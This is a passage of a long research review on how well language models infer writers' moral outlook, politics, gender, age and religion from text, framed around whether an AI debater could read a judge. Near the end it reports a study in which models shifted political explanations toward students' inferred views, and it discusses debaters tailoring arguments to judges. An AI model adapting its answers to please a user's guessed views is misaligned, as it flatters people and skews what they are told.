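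Fairness was probably the hardest foundation to predict. One analysis in the 2025 paper used 334 training runs each for care and loyalty, 307 for sanctity and 288 for authority, but only 62 for fairness. If the researchers again kept only runs that beat chance, most of the fairness classifiers must have failed to do so.

The correlations between single types of word and people's scores were weak. In the table, the last column converts each correlation into the share of people that a debater would put in the correct half by checking only whether they used more or fewer of these words than the median person. (The conversion assumes that both measures follow bell curves, which is only roughly true.)

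| Foundation | Type of word | Correlation | In the correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | Religion | 0.206 | 57% |
| Loyalty | Family | 0.114 | 54% |
| Loyalty | Friends | 0.075 | 52% |
| Fairness | Religion | −0.063 | 52% |

These studies are weak evidence that a debater could infer a judge's moral outlook. The data come from Facebook users, and the classifiers learned from labelled examples that a debater would not normally have. A current language model might do considerably better because it could follow a judge's reasoning, which word counts don't capture, but these studies didn't test that.

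### After an AI rewrite

Many people now have an AI system polish what they write, and a judge might do the same. Both papers by Sourati and colleagues tested how this affects trait inference. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini and a version of Llama rephrase texts or correct their grammar, then applied classifiers trained on the original texts to the new versions. The meaning changed little, but the classifiers became less accurate. These are the F1 scores from the 2025 paper for four of the traits:

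| Trait | Texts | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Speeches in Congress | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Sex | Speeches in Congress | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Party | Speeches in Congress | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Moral concerns | Facebook posts | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

In 2024, Sourati and colleagues described the drop in classifiers' scores after AI rewriting as slight, since most individual classifiers did not become significantly worse. But the scores were not far above chance to begin with, and rewriting removed about half of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing for moral concerns, two-fifths for party and almost all of it for age. Some of this loss may be temporary, because the classifiers had not been trained on rewritten text. A debater used to AI-rewritten questions might learn which cues survive.

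Cues that depend on subject matter seem to survive rewriting best. The correlation between sanctity and religious words was 0.206 before rewriting and 0.211 after it. The correlation between loyalty and words about friends fell only from 0.075 to 0.060, so the 2025 paper overstates the change when it counts this link as lost. Care was an exception in the 2024 paper, because rewriting made it easier to predict. Sourati and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of using people's ratings to train models to behave in certain ways.

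Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to judge writers' moral concerns as stronger than the writers had reported, and to mistake writers for older, male or Democratic. The shift towards "Democrat" was especially large. If the same happened in debate, a Republican judge who polished her questions with AI might get arguments meant for a Democrat. However, the political result comes from speeches made between the 1870s and the 2010s, when the parties' language and positions changed greatly, so the shift might be smaller for a modern judge's questions.

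### A direct reading or a guess from politics

A model might appear to infer moral outlook when it has only inferred politics. American conservatives tend to give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity, so a debater could guess from a remark about taxes that a judge is conservative, then assume that she cares about authority. The assumption would often be right, but the debater would have learned nothing about her beyond her politics, and would be wrong about a conservative judge who distrusts authority.

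Comparing people with the same politics can show whether a model detects moral concerns or only party. If a model can tell which of two conservatives cares more about authority, it must be using something other than their party. The papers by Sourati and colleagues don't settle this, because their data on party came from members of Congress and their data on moral concerns from Facebook users.

A rough calculation suggests that a debater could infer little about a judge's moral outlook from politics alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of conservatives and 30% of liberals are in the high half on authority. If a debater guessed politics correctly 65% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did from one text, and used that guess to place judges in the high or low half, it would be right 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 56% of the time. The classifiers' average F1 of 0.640 is somewhat higher,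 so they may have detected more than politics. But 40 Facebook posts may also reveal a person's politics more clearly than one text does.

Rewriting made texts sound more Democratic and made writers seem more concerned with moral matters in general. If the classifiers had inferred moral concerns mainly from politics, the first shift should have made writers seem less concerned with loyalty, authority and sanctity. This suggests that the classifiers inferred moral concerns more directly from the text, but the evidence is weak because the researchers measured the two shifts on different people's texts.

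A model may also infer moral outlook indirectly through religion. Religious words were the strongest of these cues for sanctity, and a model could use them to guess that a judge is religious and then assume a typical believer's values. In the debate on assisted dying, it might assume that the judge who mentioned the bishops thinks life is sacred, when she had asked why the law should follow them.

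## How models compare with human readers

Researchers often report that language models infer traits about as well as people do, or better. A debate organiser might read a judge's questions, find no sign of the judge's politics, and assume that the debater will find none either. That assumption is safe only if models are no better than people at spotting such signs.

### What a fair comparison needs

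Suppose a model and a political scientist each guess the party of 100 writers, and the model gets more right. This shows that the model is the better reader only if both saw the same text, the political scientist made an effort, and the record of each writer's party isn't based on a reader's opinion.

Few comparisons meet all of these conditions. In Lee and colleagues' study, researchers guessed Reddit users' parties correctly 85% of the time, but they read comments from partisan forums that GPT-4o was not given. Skorski and Landowska's models missed far fewer moral concerns than human annotators, but the answer key was based partly on the models' own labels.

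People's accuracy can depend as much on effort as on skill. For *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to guess whether tweets came from Democrats or Republicans. In a trial without strict checks, their accuracy was not significantly different from random guessing. He then admitted only workers with a verified record, and rejected the work of anyone who missed a control question with an obvious answer, such as a message whose writer claims to be a Democrat. Average accuracy was then about 80%. GPT-4's lead over these attentive workers was 13 points, but it would have been more than 40 if the comparison had used the trial results.

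### One tweet by a politician

The later version of this study, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024), is one of the fairest tests available. It used tweets from 11 countries by members of parliament, whose parties are public record. Törnberg sampled 250 tweets from each country's two largest parties, or 100 from each in three countries with fewer suitable tweets, all from the run-up to an election. He excluded replies, retweets, tweets with links and tweets under 100 characters. GPT-4 had to assign each tweet to one of the two parties without seeing any labelled examples.

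People read only the American tweets. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field labelled all 500, following the same instructions as GPT-4, and ten crowd workers labelled each tweet. Törnberg also trained two conventional classifiers, naive Bayes (which uses only word counts) and BERT (a small language model), on 5,000 other tweets from each party.

| Reader | Accuracy on American tweets |
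|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Experts, majority vote | 86.0% |
| Crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Experts, average | 83.0% |
| BERT | 80.8% |
| Crowd workers, average | 80.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 79.2% |

GPT-4 made 33 errors and the experts' majority vote made 70, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Törnberg checked the errors by hand and found no tweet where the human readers agreed on the right answer and GPT-4 got it wrong.

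One tweet praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month and the role people with the condition play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it, presumably because they link Democrats with minority rights. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican". When Törnberg asked why, it mentioned the Republican Party's opposition to abortion, an option many parents consider after a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome. He warns that this explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact. The same inference would be risky in a debate on assisted dying, because a judge of any party might ask what the law would mean for disabled people.

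GPT-4 was most accurate in the United States and least accurate in Sweden, where politicians seldom tweet about politics. It beat both classifiers in all 11 countries, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with BERT may be unfair outside the English-speaking countries, because the only version of BERT Törnberg named was trained on English text. The task was also easier than a debater's would be, because Törnberg gave GPT-4 two parties to choose from, while a Swedish judge could support any of the eight in parliament.

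An obvious objection is that politicians, unlike most judges, want readers to know which side they are on, especially just before an election. GPT-4o, a later model, was right only about 65% of the time when given one text by an ordinary Debate.org user. Törnberg ran a supplementary check on randomly selected Twitter users, but this is a weaker test because their parties are not on public record.

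People can do well with ordinary writers too, given more text. In *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"*, Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people sets of 20 tweets by members of the public. According to Penn Today, the readers were right 82% of the time about whether the writer was liberal or conservative, 76% about gender and 69% about whether the writer was over 24. The study did not compare them with a language model. Their 76% on gender isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 90% in the PAN data, because GPT-4 had 100 tweets per person and the human readers had 20.

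GPT-4 may also have seen some of the tweets in Törnberg's study during training. Senators posted the American ones in autumn 2020, before GPT-4's training data ended, and newspapers often quote senators. If the training data included a tweet, or reports of which senator was campaigning about a local airport, GPT-4 could have answered without inferring anything from the wording.

Törnberg writes that a significant share of the tweets, such as birthday wishes to staff, were nearly impossible to guess. Error rates give a rough upper limit on that share, because a reader who can only guess should get half of such tweets wrong. GPT-4 got 6.6% of all the tweets wrong, so at most about 13% can have been impossible for it, even if it made no other mistakes. The same calculation gives a limit of 28% for the experts' majority vote. Either GPT-4 found evidence in many tweets where the experts found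 none, or it remembered some of the tweets.

Memorization probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy, because the model was more accurate in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom. If it had relied mainly on memorized tweets, it should have done best where the tweets were in English and press coverage was heavy. But the two main parties may be easier to tell apart in Turkey and Poland. A cleaner test would use tweets posted after the model's training data ended.

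### Labels made by readers

Staab and colleagues could not have obtained a result like Törnberg's from their Reddit profiles, because they scored GPT-4 against labels that human readers had supplied. If a reader judged a 45-year-old man to be 30 and GPT-4 guessed 45, GPT-4's answer counted as wrong.

The sensible yardstick for labels like these is how often a second reader agrees with the first. When two readers both labelled a trait and were quite certain of it, they agreed 90% of the time (222 of 246 labels). GPT-4 matched the readers on 85.5% of all the labels, so it was nearly as good a match as another person. We can't tell from these scores whether GPT-4 was ever better than the readers. It may sometimes have been, since the readers needed the forum names to work out 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 got many of these from the comments alone.

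Labels made by readers also leave out everything the readers missed. With eight traits for each of 520 profiles, there were 4,160 possible answers. The readers recorded 1,184 and were certain enough of 1,066 to use them, about a quarter of the total. A model's score was therefore unaffected by what it said about the rest, whether it inferred them correctly or guessed wildly. Failing to penalize wild guesses is a serious problem if the model is to be a debater, because a debater has no reader to tell it which of a judge's traits are worth guessing.

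When human readers supply the labels, a model that shares their stereotypes can be scored as correct when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on texts whose authors' ages were on record, in a case chosen to run against the stereotype, and the models got the ages wrong. If a reader with the same stereotype had supplied the labels, those answers would have been scored as right. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested guesses made from people's names and used race labels supplied by a research assistant, so it describes the race scores as agreement with perceived race rather than accuracy.

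### Agreement without an answer key

Some questions about a text, such as whether it contains moral rhetoric, have no record to check answers against. Nakamura, Tan and Yean therefore tested whether models agree with people as often as people agree with one another (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026). They took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen models labelled the texts, ranging from the small and fairly old Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers, who are doctoral students, also labelled them. They had no practice on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed with one another more often.

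Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for matches that would happen by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It can be low even when people nearly always give the same answer, because two coders who both say "no" to almost everything will match most of the time without reading carefully. These are the results for the three human coders on four of the tasks:

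| What the coders looked for | Pairs of answers that matched | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Moral rhetoric | 84.7% | 0.46 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

Every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and these 12 models' average alphas with the coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the coders averaged only 0.28 with one another, and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44 with the coders.

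Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set one human coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they split. Two models picked at random also gave different answers more often when the human coders disagreed, about 25% of the time compared with 8% when the coders were unanimous.

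Much of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. When human coders judged whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, their alpha was only 0.27. It rose to 0.64 after the researchers wrote clearer rules for mixed cases, and several models then agreed with people at similar levels. Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complicated.

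The 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the difficult texts, but they agreed with the three coders less than the recent models did. Whether models outperform people can therefore depend on which people a researcher hires.

These tasks concern what a text says, not who wrote it. Agreement between people and models doesn't show that either is right, since they can share a mistake. The results are still useful for thinking about debate, because if two careful people can't agree on whether a judge's question is hostile to assisted dying, a debater's reading of it is probably unreliable too. A debater could detect such cases by checking whether several models give the same answer.

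### Exaggerated cues

A model can agree with people about which political leaning a cue suggests and still give the cue too much weight. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) studied 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 70B scored how positive each article was about the subjects it covered. Chatterjee then estimated how much these scores affected the label, adjusting for which subjects were present, and compared the experts' labels with those of three models.

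The strongest effect involved Donald Trump. The table shows how much further right the average label was for articles that were fairly positive about him (the 75th percentile) than for articles that were fairly negative (the 25th percentile). A difference of 1 would be a whole step, such as from left to centre.

| Source of the labels | Shift to the right | F1 against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.135 | – |
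| GPT-4o mini, trained on experts' labels | 0.158 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.55 |

The two models without extra training gave the cue roughly twice as much weight as the experts did. Llama agreed with the experts' labels slightly more often than GPT-4o mini without extra training, yet it exaggerated the cue's effect more, so the problem would not have shown up in an accuracy score. For six subjects, including Trump, healthcare and the Democratic Party, the experts and all three models agreed on the direction of the effect.

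Part of the gap may have causes other than exaggeration. Llama produced the sentiment scores, so its labels might follow them unusually closely, although this can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini. The experts may also have considered which outlet published an article, and so relied less on tone, while the models had only the text. The estimate for the experts is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.27.

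The labels describe articles, not their authors, so applying the result to judges requires a further inference. Suppose a judge writes that the Democratic governor's bill on assisted dying is a shambles. A debater that exaggerates in the same way will be too confident that the judge is a Republican, when she might be a Democrat who thinks the bill is badly drafted.

People make similar mistakes. A researcher on the Twitter study told Times Higher Education that people's stereotypes are generally in the right direction but that people rely on them too much. Readers often mistook women who tweeted about technology or the news for men, and they were particularly bad at recognising people with advanced degrees.

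### What people think they reveal

Judges could guard against this if they knew which of their words gave them away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can tell. They showed each of 240 American adults four short texts that a language model had written in the style of online comments. Each text contained clues to one of eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, income, occupation or relationship status. Participants rated how likely it was that an AI could infer each trait, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

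An answer of "likely" or "very likely" for the right trait counted as correct, so random answers would score 40% on average. Participants averaged 48%. Only 8% spotted the trait in all four texts, compared with about 3% expected from random answers, and 14% spotted it in none, compared with 13% expected. They did best on location and relationship status, with over 60% correct, and worst on occupation, with 21%. Participants who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely used them.

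The 48% figure may overstate how well participants did, because answering "very likely" to everything would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives half the credit for ruling out the other seven traits. Participants averaged 0.58 on this score, while answering "unlikely" to everything would have earned 0.5. However, some of the clues were so weak that participants had good reason to be sceptical. In one text, the writer mentioned finally learning to sort laundry, and the answer key listed this as a sign that the writer was single.

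Wang and colleagues then told participants which trait each text revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that an AI could no longer infer the trait. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Participants most often paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. One writer mentioned that people respected them more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Removing the clue or replacing it with something vaguer worked more often. In a ghost story about Munich's Residenz, a participant hid the location by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot", whereas ChatGPT's "a famous palace" still pointed to Munich.

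Judges would have a harder task than these participants in one respect, because nobody would warn them that they were about to reveal their occupation. But the participants had not written the texts, and people might notice more in their own writing. The survey also left out politics and religion. Judges may be more alert to political clues than to clues about their job, since readers in the Twitter study recognised politics more reliably than age or gender. Judges would most likely avoid naming their party or faith but miss less direct clues, such as a technical term that only nurses use.

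Organisers could have a model screen judges' questions, but this might miss some clues too. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compared an automatic check with the majority view of three people, who read 160 social posts and decided which of five traits a reader could infer. Across 799 decisions, the automatic check missed 75 clues that the people had noticed and flagged 8 that they had not. Nobody tested whether the inferences were correct, so the comparison shows only that this check flagged fewer clues than people did.

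A judge could also write in character as someone with different views. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 people wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half of them were lying, and they earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Members of both parties could pass as members of the other. A model might be harder to fool than these human readers. In a debate, the disguise would also lead an honest debater to spend its turns answering worries that the judge did not have.

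## Real chatbot conversations and stereotyped errors

Most of the people in the studies so far wrote for other people, in tweets, forum posts and dating profiles. A judge who questions an AI debater is writing to a machine, so chats with AI systems are closer to what the debater would see. Two studies from 2026 tested what models can infer from such chats. In one, a model read complete ChatGPT histories and inferred some traits well. In the other, a model read single conversations and seldom did better than always giving the most common answer.

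### Complete ChatGPT histories

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about a thousand messages per person. A survey of the donors supplied the ground truth. Llama 3.3 70B first flagged messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "as a single mother", and the researchers removed those messages. The same model then read the remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, and guessed each person's country, gender and age band.

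The scores below are F1 scores averaged over each trait's values, with common values counting for more. The trained classifier is a conventional program that learned from labelled examples.

| Trait | Always the most common answer | Trained classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four bands) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama did very well on country, partly because the filter didn't hide which language people wrote in, and few people outside Brazil would write to ChatGPT in Portuguese. On age, it barely beat the trained classifier, and extra text hardly helped. It placed 49% of people in the right age band after reading a quarter of their messages and 52% after reading them all. The first 5% of a history contained most of the evidence about country and gender. For the average user, that is about 50 messages, still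 probably more than a judge would write in one debate.

An earlier version of the paper reported much higher scores for age (0.84) and gender (0.90). Llama guessed again after each additional 5% of the history, and Zaman and Garimella recorded its first correct guess if it ever made one. With up to 20 attempts at a question with four possible answers, a model can score well mostly by chance, and nobody would tell a debater which of its guesses was correct.

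For religion and politics, the evidence comes from 212 of the Indian users, who also reported their faith and their vote in the 2024 general election. Llama scored 0.71 on religion, choosing between Hindu, Muslim, Christian and other. It scored 0.52 on voting, choosing between the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party. Zaman and Garimella give no baseline for either trait, but a short calculation shows what the baseline would be for any mix of people. If a share p of the group has the most common answer, a program that always gives that answer has a precision of p and a recall of 1 for that value. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p) for that value and 0 for the others. Weighting by how common each value is gives:

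weighted F1 = p × 2p / (1 + p) = 2p² / (1 + p)

The formula reproduces all three baselines in the table. For example, 66% of the 1,057 users were men, which gives 0.52 for gender.

Llama's score of 0.71 for religion is not evidence that it can infer religion from chats, because a program that always answered "Hindu" might score just as well. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the same is true of the 212 users, that program would score 2 × 0.64 / 1.8 = 0.71. If only 70% of the users were Hindu, it would score 0.58 and Llama would have beaten it. If 90% were, it would score 0.85 and Llama would have done worse. The voting score of 0.52 has the same problem, since a program that always named one party would match it if about 66% of the users had voted for that party.

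These users told Llama little about their religion or politics. Across the unfiltered histories, 34.5% of messages contained personal information, by a generous definition that treated almost every question as being about the person who asked it. Only 3% of those messages were about religion and 1.5% about political views, or roughly 1% and 0.5% of all messages. A judge in a debate on assisted dying would probably come closer to both subjects within a few questions. Llama inferred religion better from the same people's search histories, which had clues such as whether they had looked for Indian or Pakistani dramas. A judge's questions would rarely contain such clues.

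### Single conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM, a collection of 8,011 English conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. In about 60% of the conversations, the organisers had asked people to discuss their values or something controversial, which makes them more like a moral debate than most chats. The researchers gave each conversation to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and told it to choose one option for each of seven traits. Kimi did so for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, most of which were about controversial subjects.

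The table shows the percentage of correct guesses. (The paper calls this micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when a model gives one answer per trait.)

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

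Kimi beat the baseline only on gender and on whether the user was a native English speaker. On religion, it was slightly less accurate than always giving the most common answer. It may still have picked up some signal about religion, because a model that correctly identifies some Muslims but mislabels slightly more people who have no religion also falls just below the baseline. But a debater that acted on such guesses would gain nothing overall.

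Kimi usually defaulted to predicting that the user was a young, white, unmarried man with no religion, and it never predicted that anyone was 55 or older.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, to check for information that was missing from the models' answers. When the probes had to choose between two equally common values, where guessing would score 50, the best F1 scores were only around 70. The 2025 experiments with miso soup and other stereotyped topics had found much stronger effects, but they used conversations built from templates, which contain more and stronger hints than real people give.

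### Topic and demographics

Models' answers can vary between users even when the models can't tell who the users are. To find out why, Neplenbroek and colleagues added 250 questions, one at a time, to the end of real conversations and had three open models answer them. The questions covered salaries, politics, law, medical care and government benefits. The conversations came from PRISM and from a second collection of 26,521 chats, most of which began with one of 560 prewritten prompts.

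The answers differed slightly between demographic groups. Statistically significant gaps in recommended salary averaged $342 between the two groups furthest apart and never exceeded $883. In the other subjects, at most two or three answers in 50 changed. But recommended salaries differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The topics people had been discussing predicted the answers better than who they were. The next table shows the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations for pairs of PRISM users.

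| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $173 to $194 to the gap, while changing the group added $4 to $25. Models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job hunting. Their answers to political questions were more liberal after conversations about racism or the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale*, and more conservative after conversations about immigration policy or pets.

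Topic and demographics overlap somewhat. Younger people, for instance, talk more about job hunting. Adding topic to the statistical model typically reduced the influence of demographic traits by about 15%. But in the second collection, the organisers had supplied most of the opening prompts, so topic revealed little about the person, yet it was still the best predictor of the answers.

A model can therefore appear to adapt to a person when it is only reacting to the subject. In a debate on assisted dying, every judge discusses the same subject, so this effect should be much the same for all of them. It could still vary with the side issues each judge raises. If a judge asks about pressure from relatives, a debater might talk about relatives for the rest of the debate without having guessed anything about the judge's age, faith or politics.

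### Why the two studies disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers scored the guesses differently. Weighted F1 penalizes always giving the same answer more than accuracy does, so it makes a model's lead over that baseline look larger. On gender, Llama led the baseline of always guessing "male" by 24 points in weighted F1 (0.76 against 0.52). In accuracy, it led by ten points (about 76% against 66%), close to Kimi's lead of nine. The results differ more on age, where Llama led by 12 points in accuracy and Kimi fell two points short of the baseline.

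The most obvious reason for the rest of the gap is the amount of text. Llama had around a thousand messages per person, while Kimi had one conversation, typically a few turns long. Some clues about age, such as questions about exams or retirement, may come up only once in hundreds of messages. But length can't be the whole explanation, since most of Llama's success on age came from the first quarter of each history, although that quarter was still far longer than a PRISM conversation.

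The studies also tested different sets of traits. Llama did best on country, which Kimi was not asked to guess. Kimi did best on English proficiency, which shows directly in a person's grammar and word choice. So both studies found that models do best on traits that affect the language itself. Neither study found that a model could infer religion from chats better than a sensible default guess would.

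The participants differed too. Zaman and Garimella recruited from four countries where people write in different languages and mention different currencies and exams, while PRISM's conversations were all in English. Llama also reasoned briefly before each guess, whereas Kimi had to name all seven traits at once with its reasoning mode switched off. Kimi had one advantage, because self-descriptions were left in the conversations it read, though few contained any.

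A direct test would give one model both the complete history and a single conversation from each person. Until someone runs it, the PRISM results are probably the better guide to what a model could infer from a judge's questions in one debate, because the amount of text is similar. The ChatGPT results are more relevant to a judge who hears the same debater in dozens of debates. Stronger models might do better than Llama or Kimi did.

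### Users' ratings of inferred politics

Neither study tested politics well, since Neplenbroek and colleagues did not ask Kimi about it and the Indian voting score has no baseline. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had users judge what models had inferred. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI system. They sent an average of 90 queries each, mostly about coursework, writing and everyday problems. GPT-4.1 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then read each student's conversation and wrote a paragraph describing the student's political views.

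The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description as somewhat or very accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. The remaining cases include refusals to guess as well as mistakes. Both models declined far more often on politics than on personality, presumably because requests for help with statistics homework reveal little about a student's politics.

These percentages probably overstate how much the models inferred about the students. A paragraph can be vague enough to suit almost anyone, and a student who reads that she "values fairness and practical solutions" might call it somewhat accurate. The researchers didn't show students descriptions written for somebody else, which would have revealed how many would accept those too. The sample was also small, and the 71% represents only 27 people.

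Jain and colleagues also checked whether the inferences affected what the models wrote. Each model explained policies on ten political topics, such as taxes and abortion, with and without access to the student's conversation. Students then rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings on average. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had described those views accurately. For students who rated the description very accurate, the shift was about 0.4 points larger for Claude and 0.2 points larger for GPT-4.1 Mini than for students whose politics the model had declined to guess.

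Some of this link may come from students who rate everything generously, since the same students scored both the descriptions and the explanations. If the effect is real, it happened without the reward for pleasing the reader that a debater would have.

### Errors that follow stereotypes

An average score doesn't show who gets misread. In the ChatGPT histories, Llama correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It took 165 of the 360 women for men, and only 56 of the 697 men for women. (For the few others it presumably gave no usable answer.)

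These error rates make a guess of "female" more reliable than a guess of "male". If a panel had equal numbers of men and women and Llama made the same errors about them, its "female" guesses would be right about 86% of the time, because it seldom mistakes a man for a woman. Its "male" guesses would be right only 66% of the time, because it would also mistake nearly half of the women for men. A debater that treated both guesses as equally reliable would regularly address women as if they were men.

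Llama made similar mistakes about country. It correctly identified the country of 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. For 124 people, it chose a country outside the four in the study, including the United States 98 times and the United Kingdom 15 times.

To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that Llama had written with its guesses. Four assumptions kept appearing:

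- People who discuss technical subjects are men.
- People with technical skills live in the West.
- People who write fluent English are American.
- People with up-to-date interests are young.

A model's explanation may be a rationalisation, and only one person sorted these explanations into types, but the errors fit the same pattern even if we ignore the explanations. Each assumption also has some truth in it. For example, most programmers are men. The models go wrong by giving the cue too much weight, as two of the models in Chatterjee's study of news articles did with attitudes to Donald Trump.

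Llama did worst on older people. It placed 69% of those aged 18 to 24 in the right band, 51% of those aged 25 to 34, 35% of those aged 35 to 44, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Stereotypes may not be the only reason, because 6% of the users were 45 or over, and a forecaster who knew this would seldom guess that band without strong evidence. However, nobody had told Llama how many older people there were, so its tendency to avoid that guess must have come from its own defaults.

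Kimi also never guessed the oldest age group in PRISM. A debater with these defaults would do badly before a panel of retired doctors. If a 68-year-old judge asked precise questions about medical software, the debater might assume she was half that age and leave out the arguments about old age that matter most to her.

### Three exam answers

Formal writing can push a guess about age in the opposite direction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, from October 2026, is a detailed study of one such case. It used three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question in a biology exam at an American community college, "What is happiness? Are you happy?":

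- A boy of 17 wrote that happiness is a concept with many interpretations, and that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy.
- A woman of 28 wrote that happiness comes from within and feels like being at home. She said that she was happy, and listed her roof, her full belly, her car and her phone.
- A man of 45 wrote that happiness is having no worries, and season tickets to his favourite ice hockey team. He was happy even without the tickets.

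In one study, the youngest of three writers sounds the most mature and the oldest sounds the most boyish. Six models had to match each writer's answers to one of the labels "17M", "28F" and "45M" and state their confidence. In a separate test, they had to estimate each writer's age without seeing the labels. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as correct if it was within three years of his age or gave a range that included it. The study had 1,081 sessions in total.

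| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult | Correct estimates of his age without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

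Random matching would get a third of the answers right, so the bottom three models did no better than chance. They matched the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman more than half the time. GPT-4o is from 2024, but the other two were recent models when the study ran in July 2026.

All six models did much worse without the labels. With labels, a model only has to decide which of three people fits each text best, and it can rule out the worst fits. A debater usually has one judge and no list of possible ages, so its task is closer to the version without labels. But a debater rarely needs to know a judge's age to within three years.

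Accuracy also depended on how the researcher introduced the answers. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt described them as coming from a community-college biology final. That description applied to all three answers, so it gave no reason to change any match. When the researcher instead reminded the models that writers may adapt their register to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, and Claude Fable 5 made no mistakes in 24 sessions. The reminder made no detectable difference to the three weakest models. Debate judges also write for an occasion, and a capable debater could remind itself of that.

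All of these numbers come from three texts. The 1,081 sessions repeat the same small puzzle, so they show how consistently each model solves it but almost nothing about how it would do on other writers. A model that always made the same one-to-one match would score 100%, 33% or 0%, depending on the match. So neither Claude Fable 5's 94% nor DeepSeek's 23% is an estimate of how often the model can tell people's ages. The study also chose texts that go against the stereotype, and it had no human readers for comparison. Many people would probably also have attributed the boy's answer to an adult. The study does show that several recent models can make this mistake almost every time and with great confidence.

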